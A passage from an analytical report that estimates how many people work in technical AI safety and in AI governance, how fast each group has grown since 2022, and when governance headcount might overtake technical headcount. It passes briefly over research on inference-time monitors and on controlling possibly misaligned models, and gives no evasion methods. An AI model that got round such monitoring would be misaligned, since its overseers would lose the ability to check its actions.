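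Conference papers also show only part of the research. The three conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so these figures leave out a lot of work on rejected papers, although some are accepted later. They also exclude workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where safety organisations publish much of their work. Anthropic has authors on 51 of the safety papers, compared with 107 for DeepMind and 74 for OpenAI, yet McAleese lists Anthropic's team as the largest of the three. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), which measures the same thing for AI companies, warns that publication volume might have little connection to what the study was really meant to find out. The conference data are even less useful for governance, because only 34 of the 2,328 papers concern policy, governance, strategy or forecasting.

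### Why publication counts can reach the thousands

In *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that tracks research trends, counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The three machine learning conferences accepted only 585 safety papers in the same six years, about one for every 96 in the Observatory's data.

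Part of the difference arises because the Observatory searches journals and conferences of every kind. The rest comes from its definition of AI safety. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no widely accepted standard for what to include, so the Observatory wrote its own. The resulting definition seems broad, since Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most articles, with 93, while Anthropic and OpenAI are not. A paper on making a car's cameras more reliable could easily fit a broad definition, but McAleese excluded such work.

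These articles average about 9,400 a year. If each took half a year of full-time work in total, they would represent 4,700 FTEs, nearly eight times McAleese's technical total. As with Leech's academic estimate, the figure is high because the research field is so large.

The Observatory's data are more useful for finding gaps in McAleese's list. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 articles, more than half the American number, and Tsinghua University ranked second in the world with 588. The definition inflates both countries' totals, but it would have to inflate China's far more to explain why McAleese's technical list includes only ten people at a Chinese institution.

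Another approach is to classify jobs instead of papers. CSET has done this for people who develop AI systems of any kind, using job advertisements and employee profiles. It found about 519,000 such workers in the United States in March 2026, far fewer than earlier studies had counted, because it excluded people who only use AI tools in their work. The same method could identify safety researchers regardless of how their employer describes itself. It would work less well for AI companies and government institutes that advertise for a "Member of Technical Staff", because that title does not show what the person works on.

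### Estimates by research agenda

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety divides the field by research agenda, a group of projects with a shared approach to a problem. The 2025 edition has a line for estimated FTEs under each agenda. This can capture people whom a count by organisation misses, because a professor and a company engineer working on the same problem can appear under the same agenda.

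Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), for instance, covers classifiers, monitors and other defences that operate while a model is in use, and describes the general approach as engineering. Some people who build safeguards into products would fit this category, although McAleese probably did not count them.

However, adding up the agendas would count many people more than once. Someone who uses interpretability tools to build a monitor could belong under both safeguards and interpretability. The number of names listed under an agenda also isn't a count of FTEs. The ten names in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is a full-time interpretability researcher. The estimates are better for comparing the sizes of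 agendas than for measuring the size of the field.

### How many technical people McAleese missed

The lowest estimate for the companies includes only the reader's correction for DeepMind, which adds ten people. The highest counts all 373 safety staff in Olson's tally as technical FTEs, which adds about 290. If half of the 373 do work that McAleese would have counted, the increase is about 100.

The university estimate starts from the 744 conference papers from 2025. If a fifth of them had links to known safety organisations or funders, a slightly higher share than in 2026, about 600 did not. If each of those 600 papers had five authors who each spent between a tenth and a fifth of a year on it, they represent 300 to 600 FTEs.

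Two further adjustments lower this. Some papers would not meet McAleese's definition, so the low estimate keeps half of them, the middle one two-thirds, and the high one all. Some of the authors also belong to university groups that he did list, so each estimate subtracts 130 FTEs. That is probably too much, because the calculation had already excluded papers from some of these groups, which have links to known safety organisations or funders.

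| Source of missing people | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 10 | 100 | 290 |
| Universities and other unlisted authors | 20 | 170 | 470 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total missing** | **70** | **310** | **800** |
| **Technical total, with McAleese's 604** | **about 670** | **about 910** | **about 1,400** |

Only the UK figure uses an official staff number, but the 50 people subtracted from it are McAleese's guess. The number of conference papers and the share with links to safety organisations are measured, though both depend on a language model's judgement. The company tally is a journalist's rough estimate. The number of authors per paper, the time they spend and the proportion of relevant work are guesses.

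The estimate depends most on the time assumed per paper. Dividing McAleese's 604 FTEs by the roughly 150 linked papers of 2025 gives four years of full-time work per paper, which would add 2,400 people if applied to the other 600 papers. Four years is much too high, because safety organisations also test models, train newcomers and write reports not submitted to these conferences. But half a year could be too low, since it leaves out rejected papers and work published elsewhere. Asking a sample of the 2025 authors how they divided their time would narrow the range more than finding another dozen small organisations.

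## How fast each side has grown since 2022

Between September 2022 and September 2025, McAleese's technical total rose from 277 to 604 FTEs, which works out to about 30% a year. His non-technical total, the closest figure to a governance count, rose from 86 to 489 FTEs, or 78% a year. However, his *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives much lower annual rates of 21% for technical FTEs and "approximately 30%" for non-technical ones.

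The published growth rates are too low for the period since 2022, because they cover 2010 to 2025 and are based on counts that overstate the field's size in its early years. The 78% figure for governance is too high, because McAleese's 2022 list left out many governance organisations that already existed. After allowing for these problems, the best estimates are 20% to 30% a year for technical work and about 50% a year for governance.

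### Rates from the two counts

The annual rate between two counts is:

annual growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1/years) − 1

For governance, 489 ÷ 86 is about 5.7, and the cube root of 5.7 is about 1.78, which gives 78%. The result depends on which version of each total goes into the formula:

| Figures used | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's published rates, 2010–2025 | 21% | about 30% |
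| His rounded totals (300 to 600, 100 to 500) | 26% | 71% |
| Added-up rows (277 to 604, 86 to 489) | 30% | 78% |
| Governance base of 70, after Mauricio's objections | – | 91% |

McAleese's first technical total for 2025, 620, would give annual growth of 31%. The governance rate is more sensitive to the choice of counts because its 2022 base is small. Rounding the 2022 count from 86 to 100 lowers the rate by about nine percentage points, and also rounding the 2025 count from 489 to 500 raises it by about one.

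Both counts also contain a lot of guesswork about individual organisations. If the errors are random and as large as the narrower ranges for 2022 suggest, the technical count grew by 12% to 50% a year and the governance count by 55% to 106% a year.

If McAleese found only half the field in both counts, his totals would be wrong but the growth rate would still be right. But he changed his method between the counts, which does distort the rate. In 2025 he searched with an AI tool, included a wider range of risks and no longer looked for people outside the listed organisations.

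### Why the published rates are lower

McAleese's estimates for earlier years are too high because he gave every organisation its 2025 headcount from the year it began, which makes later growth look slower than it was. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals from his table reproduces the published growth rate of 21% a year, so this assumption and the long period covered account for that rate.

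The method also leaves out all hiring by existing groups. Anthropic's safety team grew from 15 to 40 people between the two counts, but the yearly totals count it as 40 people from 2021 onwards. For 2022 to 2025 alone, the yearly totals rise by only 16% a year for technical work and 18% for governance.

The published governance rate also assumes constant percentage growth, which a straight line doesn't have, and McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. A straight line fitted to the rows he printed rises by about 33 people a year, which is 35% growth from 2015 to 2016, when the field was small, and 8% from 2024 to 2025.

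He did not explain how he got 30% from a linear model, but that figure matches the compound annual growth from the first yearly total, ten people in 2010, to the last. Those ten are the governance staff he estimated for DeepMind in 2025, and his method counts all of them from 2010 because the company began that year. If DeepMind had one such person in 2010, the same calculation would give 51%.

After a reader objected to the early figures, McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Applying this assumption to the 2025 lists gives about 160 people on each side in 2022, and annual growth of 56% for technical work and 46% for governance. But McAleese had found 277 technical researchers in 2022, so the assumption gives too low a figure for that year. Growth rates reconstructed from a 2025 list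 can vary widely with the assumptions used, so even an incomplete count made in 2022 is better evidence.

### Where the additional people work

Comparing the two lists row by row shows how much of the increase is real growth:

| Source of the change, 2022–2025 | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the 2022 list | +26 | +90 |
| Organisations founded since 2023 | +238 | +195 |
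| Older organisations missing from the 2022 list | +143 | +128 |
| "Other" category, dropped in 2025 | −80 | −10 |
| **Total change** | **+327** | **+403** |

New organisations are the largest source of growth on both sides, and by 2025 they employed about 40% of the people on each list. Three government bodies, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American centre, account for 85 of the 195 people at new governance organisations. Without them, governance would still have grown by 67% a year. The UK institute also employs 50 of the 238 people at new technical organisations. Using its official figure of about 90 technical staff would raise the technical growth rate from 30% to 32%.

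The two sides differ most in what happened at organisations that McAleese had already listed in 2022. On the technical side, the net gain of 26 people combines large gains and losses. Apart Research added 26 people, Anthropic 25 and DeepMind ten. CHAI lost 15, at least on paper, and four groups with a combined 30 people closed or disappeared from the list. The number of technical groups grew, but the average size of a named group barely changed, from 9.4 people in 2022 to 9.2 in 2025.

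The average governance organisation grew from 6.3 people to 10.9. GovAI, which went from ten to 40, is the clearest case of real expansion, because nearly all its work is on AI governance. Epoch AI added 16 people, and CSET and Open Philanthropy added ten each. The Leverhulme Centre's increase of 21 probably comes mostly from looser counting. McAleese kept his governance figures for OpenAI and DeepMind at ten each, although both companies grew, so he may have missed some growth there.

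Older organisations missing from the 2022 list add 271 people across the two sides, but many of those people already had the same jobs in 2022. The Future Society, an AI policy group with 18 FTEs in 2025, was founded in 2014, according to McAleese's own table. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, with 15 each, were founded in 2018 and 2017. The largest omission on the technical side is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2018 and has 20 people.

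### Growth rates with the missing organisations added

Nobody knows how large these older organisations were in 2022. Assuming they already had as many staff as in 2025 gives the largest possible correction, unless some of them have shrunk since. This adds 128 people to the 2022 governance count, for a total of 214, and 143 to the technical count, for a total of 420.

| Staff of the missing organisations in 2022 | Technical growth a year | Governance growth a year |
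|---|---|---|
| None (McAleese's original totals) | 30% | 78% |
| Half their 2025 staff | 20% | 48% |
| All their 2025 staff | 13% | 32% |
| All their 2025 staff, without "Other" | 21% | 34% |

The 13% for technical work is almost certainly too low, because the 2022 total includes some people twice. McAleese's "Other" category that year included participants in SERI MATS, which has its own entry of 20 in 2025. The last row avoids this by leaving "Other" out of the 2022 base, which is fairer because the 2025 lists have no such category. On that basis, technical work grew by 31% a year if the missing technical groups had half their 2025 staff in 2022.

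Looser counting at broad institutes has little effect on the lower estimate of governance growth. Reducing the Leverhulme Centre, Ada Lovelace and AI Now to a quarter of their entries lowers the 2025 total to 448, but it also removes 22 people from the adjusted 2022 base, so the growth rate is 33% instead of 32%.

A different 2022 count would change the comparison much more. Benjamin Hilton used the AI Watch database to estimate that 196 technical and 151 governance people were working on AI safety at the end of that year. From that estimate to McAleese's 2025 totals, each side grew by about 50% a year. These growth rates are less reliable than ones based on McAleese alone, because he and Hilton defined governance differently. But they show that the faster growth of governance depends on how many policy people were already working on AI risk in 2022, the number with the weakest evidence.

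Even in the 2025 post's graphs, which count every organisation at its 2025 size, governance grew by a slightly higher percentage than technical safety after 2022. The technical total rises by 218 people and the governance total by 195, but governance started smaller. One commenter on the post thought governance was growing "even slower than technical safety, even in the last 3 years", and the graphs could easily give that impression because the technical total rises by more people.

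### Evidence from outside the staff lists

The number of Google Scholar profiles that academics have tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, which is growth of at least 88% a year. This is close to the rate from McAleese's staff counts, and the profile count does not depend on a list of organisations.

The tag probably overstates the growth in the number of people. A law professor who has studied automated decisions for a decade can add "AI governance" to a profile in seconds, and had more reason to in 2025, when the subject was better known. Few people are likely to remove a tag when they move to other work. The profiles still suggest that academic interest grew quickly, including among researchers with no connection to effective altruism.

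For technical work, the best evidence of this kind is the number of safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, which averaged fewer than 100 a year from 2019 to 2024 and reached 744 in 2025. Some of the increase comes from growth in the conferences. But the share of these papers with links to known safety organisations and funders has fallen, so research without those links has grown faster. McAleese's lists cover the researchers doing that work poorly in both years, so his 30% growth estimate may be too low for technical work as a whole.

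Training programmes have grown too. MATS had about 31 fellows in summer 2022, according to a comment under McAleese's first post. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives about 120 fellows per cohort and about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. The number of fellows grew by about 40% a year. The number of applicants grew much faster, so the share accepted fell from a third in 2022 to about one in 18 in 2026. MATS now also offers tracks in policy and technical governance, so not all of its growth is on the technical side.

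One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships that year, and that a number in the mid-hundreds will finish governance fellowships, spread over 15 to 20 programmes. If the governance figure is about 500, there are four or five research fellows for each governance fellow, compared with only 1.2 technical people for each person in governance in McAleese's 2025 totals.

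Governance employers depend less on fellowships, so governance is not necessarily about to fall behind. A regulator can hire a lawyer or an economist who already knows how government works, and some public posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, none of which a fellowship provides.

The number of research fellows is more than three times McAleese's entire technical total, but it is also a poor guide to how many people join the technical side. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If every programme matched that rate, fellowships would produce 1,600 to 2,000 new workers in 2026. The field may already be much larger than McAleese found, but most of the gap probably exists because most graduates of the less selective programmes do not get full-time jobs in AI safety. Some fellowships are short or remote, and employers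 say they lack senior researchers to supervise beginners.

Some people also attend more than one programme, so adding up graduates counts them at least twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 more who had gone directly between the fellowships at GovAI and ERA. The governance programmes are about half the size of MATS, so the error may be proportionally larger for governance.

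### Growth at AI companies

The leading AI companies have grown much faster than either side of AI safety. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, according to Pasricha in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770 later that year. By November 2026, Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is about 62 times as many as at the start of 2023, which means its workforce nearly tripled each year on average.

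McAleese estimated that Anthropic's technical safety team had 15 people in 2022 and 40 in 2025, which works out to growth of 39% a year. The 2025 figure is probably too low. In March 2026, Olson put the safety staff of Anthropic and DeepMind together at roughly 170. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, its safety team would have grown 11-fold since 2022, while the company's total staff grew about 35-fold between the start of 2023 and May 2026. Safety researchers have almost certainly become a smaller share of the company, although many of the new employees work in sales, support and other jobs that do not make AI more capable.

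Anthropic is an extreme case, and AI development as a whole may have grown more slowly than a few companies did. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* cited figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 people in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years. The commenter concluded that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, technical safety, at 20% to 30%, would be falling slightly behind, while governance, at about 50%, would be growing faster.

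Far more people work in AI development than in AI safety, so the same percentage growth adds many more developers than safety researchers. If the American workforce of about 519,000 AI developers grew by 1%, it would gain about 5,200 people, nearly five times as many as McAleese found in technical and non-technical AI safety worldwide. CSET counted 331,445 job advertisements for AI developers in the United States in 2025, about a fifth of the total since 2010.

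## Whether governance headcount overtook technical headcount after 2023

No published count has found more people in governance than in technical AI safety. In McAleese's lists, the gap narrowed from 3.2 technical FTEs for each non-technical one in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025 (or 1.3 using his first technical total of 620).

A small reclassification would reverse the technical lead. In 2025 there were 604 technical and 489 governance staff, a gap of 115. Each person moved from the technical list to the governance list narrows the gap by two, so moving 58 people would put governance ahead. The UK AI Security Institute alone has 50 technical FTEs on McAleese's list.

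### The ratio since 2022

| Count | Technical | Governance | Technical per governance worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech's method, 2022 | 580 | 100 | 5.8 |
| McAleese, 2022 | 277 | 86 | 3.2 |
| 80,000 Hours' combined estimate, 2022 | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |
| McAleese, 2022, with missing organisations at half their 2025 size | 349 | 150 | 2.3 |
| McAleese, 2022, with missing organisations at full size and without "Other" | 340 | 204 | 1.7 |
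| AI Watch, 2022 | 196 | 151 | 1.3 |
| McAleese, 2025 | 604 | 489 | 1.2 |

How much the technical-to-governance ratio fell depends on which count for 2022 is right. Hilton's three methods put governance at 15% to 44% of the field that year, and McAleese's 2025 lists put it at 45%. If the AI Watch figures are right, the balance has hardly changed.

Comparing McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts avoids differences between estimators, but he searched more thoroughly in 2025 and found governance groups he had overlooked in 2022. Adding those groups and the technical ones he had missed to the 2022 count lowers that year's ratio of technical to governance workers to about 2. For the ratio to have already been 1.2 in 2022, he would have had to count the technical workers correctly but miss more than 60% of about 224 governance workers.

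Some of the change is certainly real. The three government bodies on his governance list did not exist in 2022, and GovAI has grown from ten people to 40. These four organizations added 115 governance workers, more than his total governance count for 2022. The ratio probably fell, but from about 2 rather than 3.2.

There is no full count for 2023 or 2024, so the timing is harder to establish. In early 2024 McAleese suggested updating his old total of 400 by applying his 28% growth rate to the whole field, which gives about 580 people. This assumes that the technical and governance headcounts grew equally fast, so it can't show whether the balance between them changed.

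The starting dates in McAleese's 2025 lists give some evidence on whether governance overtook technical work. Governance organisations that began in 2022 had 41 FTEs by 2025, compared with 88 for those that began in 2023 and 96 for those that began in 2024. Technical groups that began in 2023 had more, with 136 FTEs, because they included the UK institute's testing teams, METR and Apollo Research. Governance had more FTEs than technical work only among organisations that began in 2024, by 96 to 83, and more than half of those 96 work at the European AI Office. Organisations that began in 2025 had 24 FTEs in technical work and 11 in governance, though the lists stop in September.

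### Claims that governance is larger

Nobody appears to have claimed in print that more people now work on governance than on technical safety. The nearest claims are about where the field directs money and advice. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that MIRI had left technical alignment for governance, and guessed that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours were putting about as much into governance and outreach as into technical alignment, but admitted not knowing the real proportions. Even an equal split of new money and recruits would only bring governance closer to parity, because the technical side started larger.

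Comparing governance staff with alignment researchers alone gives a different answer. In June 2026 *PSA*, a LessWrong post by two people who work on AI safety, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The exceptions it named were the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some individuals. It described much of the field's other work as indirect, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, and keeping models under control even if they are misaligned.

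On that definition, the governance headcount is far larger than the technical one. McAleese's 2025 list has only 12 active FTEs in groups he classed as theoretical safety or agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner would behave. But most of what the post called indirect is still technical AI safety, and the post was later updated to say that where to draw the line was uncertain.

A reply to *PSA*, apparently by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, estimated that "probably a few hundred people" were doing "direct alignment work", including research on current models, such as methods for supervising systems that are hard to check. If "a few hundred" means 300, the 489 people on McAleese's governance list outnumber alignment researchers by more than three to two. Someone who uses "alignment" to mean all technical safety could easily conclude that governance had overtaken technical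 safety.

Job advertisements come closer to counting people, though they show hiring, not headcount. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers' demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, but that research remained the skill they wanted most. The charity's job board listed an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Government jobs briefly outnumbered non-profit ones in early 2024.

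The board's staff choose which jobs to list, and they were getting better at finding jobs over the same period. 80,000 Hours noted that the rise in policy jobs also coincided with the charity's decision to rank governance as its top career path. Some of the rise may therefore reflect what the staff were looking for.

A longer dataset from the same board covers 3,654 postings from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 890 listed policy skills and 1,157 listed research skills but not policy skills, a ratio of 1.3 technical postings per governance posting. Adding jobs that listed software engineering but not research raises the technical count to about 1,550 and the ratio to 1.7. Some of the research jobs may be in law or social science, so the lower ratio could be more accurate. Neither ratio is evidence that employers were hiring more governance staff than technical staff.

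### Moving evaluators and broad institutes

Evaluators are the largest group that could reasonably count as either technical or governance staff, depending on whether one sorts them by task or by employer. If McAleese had sorted the UK institute's 50 technical FTEs by employer, moving them to governance, he would have counted 554 technical people and 539 in governance.

McAleese's first version, which counted 620 technical FTEs, listed the training organisation Apart Research twice, and the way this duplicate is corrected can determine which group is larger. With the UK evaluators moved to governance, deleting Apart's 40-person row leaves 530 technical and 539 governance workers, so governance leads by nine. McAleese's own correction, a single entry of 30, instead leaves technical work 15 ahead.

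METR and Apollo Research, which have 31 and 19 FTEs, also mainly test models. Counting them as governance along with the UK evaluators puts governance ahead by 589 to 504. This is less natural, because both are independent research groups and not government bodies. But an American advocate who counted governance staff in the United States gave Apollo's 20 researchers, alongside GovAI's, as an example of Britain's concentration of AI governance researchers.

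The governance list also has doubtful entries. One Leverhulme Centre employee suggested counting only a quarter of its 25 FTEs. Making that cut and dropping the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, on the grounds that they are general AI ethics institutes, would remove 49 people. Technical work would then lead by 554 to 490 if the UK evaluators are counted as governance. If METR and Apollo are also counted as governance, governance leads by 540 to 504 even after these cuts.

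A count that sorts the UK evaluators by task should sort the European AI Office's staff the same way. Stan described the office's 36-person team as an evaluation unit and reported that in August 2026 the EU would gain the power to demand access to the most capable models. If the whole team does technical testing, moving it from governance to the technical count gives 640 technical people and 453 in governance, a wider lead than McAleese found. Sorting by task instead of by employer therefore raises the technical count and lowers the governance count at both institutions.

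Even if McAleese put every job in the right category, his guesses about staff numbers could have led him to the wrong conclusion about which field was larger. If the errors on each side are random and proportionally as large as the narrower 2022 ranges, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that governance was already larger in September 2025. This estimate allows only for mistakes about the organisations he listed, not for people he missed.

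### The order under different definitions

The next table applies these choices to McAleese's lists and then to the corrected staff totals. The rows for "severe risks" and "all AI policy" use the narrow and broad governance totals, respectively.

| Definition | Technical | Governance | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **McAleese's 2025 rows** | | | |
| As published | 604 | 489 | Technical by 115 |
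| UK evaluators in governance | 554 | 539 | Technical by 15 |
| The same, with broad institutes cut | 554 | 490 | Technical by 64 |
| UK institute, METR and Apollo in governance | 504 | 589 | Governance by 85 |
| The same, with broad institutes cut | 504 | 540 | Governance by 36 |
| **With official government staff figures** | | | |
| Severe risks | 644 | 479 | Technical by 165 |
| Severe risks, UK evaluators in governance | 554 | 569 | Governance by 15 |
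| All AI policy | 644 | 649 | Governance by 5 |
| All AI policy, with missing governance organisations | 644 | 743 | Governance by 99 |
| **With missing technical researchers as well (middle estimate)** | | | |
| Severe risks | 910 | 479 | Technical by 431 |
| All AI policy, with missing governance organisations | 910 | 743 | Technical by 167 |
| The same, with UK evaluators in governance | 820 | 833 | Governance by 13 |

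Governance leads in six of the 12 rows, but the rows are not equally plausible. Two of the six depend on moving METR and Apollo, which are independent research groups, and in three others governance leads by 15 people or fewer. The two rows for all AI policy that use only government staff figures compare a broad count of governance with a narrow count of technical work. They count a Brussels official who promotes robotics research but leave out a university engineer who makes medical software more reliable.

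A broad technical count would be much larger, perhaps 4,700 FTEs based on the Emerging Technology Observatory's data. The broad governance count would also grow under an equally broad definition, because it leaves out civil servants in ordinary ministries and most academics who write about AI policy. Nobody has measured those groups, so it is unknown which count would be larger.

If both fields are defined narrowly, it is easier to defend the claim that technical staff still outnumber governance staff. The lowest estimate of the technical total, after allowing for people the count missed, is about 670. The governance count for severe risks is 479, and adding four American policy groups and five national institutes that it left out raises it to about 573. Counting all 160 non-technical employees of the UK institute, including its accountants and recruiters, brings it to 653. The technical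 total is still slightly higher, provided that evaluators count as technical.

The UK figure in these totals assumes that half of the institute's non-technical staff work on policy or strategy, which gives 80 people. The institute's job advertisements suggest that this guess is about right. In 84 of its 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours board, the institute asked for policy skills, and in 27 of those it also asked for research skills. If its 250 employees have the same mix of skills as its advertisements, between 66 and 98 of them do policy work, depending on whether jobs that combine both count as policy work.

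McAleese may also have missed governance staff at AI companies. Policy skills appeared in 90 of 645 postings by AI companies, or 14%. Applying that share to the 373 safety staff in Olson's tally gives about 52 policy people at four companies, while McAleese listed 20. This estimate is rough because the tally may not include policy teams, but 32 more people would not change the order in most of the rows.

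The American advocate's count gives stronger reason to doubt that technical headcount exceeds governance headcount. The advocate used websites and LinkedIn to count 202.5 FTE governance researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates in the United States, about 258 in total, excluding government employees, Epoch AI and the advocate's own organisation. McAleese's comparable American entries total 135 to 190, depending on whether they include Open Philanthropy and several groups that work internationally. Replacing them with the advocate's total would raise his governance count from 489 to between 557 and 612, compared with 604 technical FTEs.

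That would make the two sides about equal before any correction for missing technical researchers. But the advocate's total includes support staff, divided between research and advocacy, so it is higher than a count of people working directly on policy. The advocate also deliberately included people who would not say they worked on AI safety, and did not publish the list, so nobody can check how many of them work on severe risks.

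Publications suggest the missing technical group is large and growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at a set of leading conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, roughly doubling each year. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences, not at the three conferences devoted to ethics.

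The earlier estimate of missing academics used 744 papers from three conferences. Using 1,282 papers instead, with the same assumptions about authors and time, would raise the middle estimate of the technical total from 910 to about 1,120. *Whose Safety?* may define safety more broadly, in which case the increase should be smaller.

Academics who study governance are missing as well. More than 300 people on Google Scholar list "AI governance" as an interest. If none of them were on McAleese's list and each spent one day a week on the subject, they would add 60 FTEs. If they all worked on it full time, they would add 300, which would put governance ahead under the broad definition with the middle technical estimate of 910. An increase that large is unlikely, because some of them already work at listed organisations and most academics also teach.

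### When the two sides would cross

If both sides keep growing at constant rates, the number of years until governance catches up is:

years = ln(T ÷ G) / ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + t))

T and G are the current technical and governance totals, t and g are their annual growth rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. With T = 604 and G = 489, the top of the fraction is about 0.21. If the technical total grows by 20% a year and the governance total by 48%, the bottom is also about 0.21, so the two totals would be equal about one year after McAleese's September 2025 count.

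| Source of the growth rates | Technical | Governance | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two lists | 30% | 78% | May 2026 |
| Missing organisations at half size in 2022 | 20% | 48% | September 2026 |
| Missing organisations at full size in 2022 | 13% | 32% | January 2027 |
| The same, without "Other" | 21% | 34% | October 2027 |
| McAleese's published rates | 21% | 30% | August 2028 |

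If the projection starts from McAleese's first technical total of 620, the earliest date moves to June 2026 and the latest to January 2029. The first two dates in the table have already passed, so governance may now be larger even by his definitions. But these dates assume that past growth continued, and nobody has repeated the count to check.

Assuming constant percentage growth also gives an earlier date for governance headcount overtaking technical headcount. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's technical total rose by an average of 109 people a year and his governance total by 134. If those yearly increases continued, governance would gain 25 people a year on technical work and would not catch up until 2030. If the AI Watch figures for 2022 are right, the two headcounts have grown at almost the same rate, and governance would take more than a decade to overtake technical work.

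Government hiring since the count has been too slow to support the earlier dates. At 48% growth, governance would have added about 235 people between September 2025 and September 2026. The European AI Office, the largest governance entry on the list, added about 20 staff across all its work in the first ten months of that period, and the US centre lost staff. Much of the growth up to 2025 came from governments setting up new institutes, which each country does only once. Think tanks and campaign groups would have had to hire unusually quickly to make up the difference.

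Technical headcount has probably kept growing, since training programmes expect four or five research fellows to graduate in 2026 for every governance fellow. Many of those graduates will not find full-time jobs in the field, but governance organisations would still have to hire far more people from outside the fellowships to overtake technical headcount. That could happen by the end of 2026, but the evidence on hiring makes it less likely than it would seem from the fastest growth rates.
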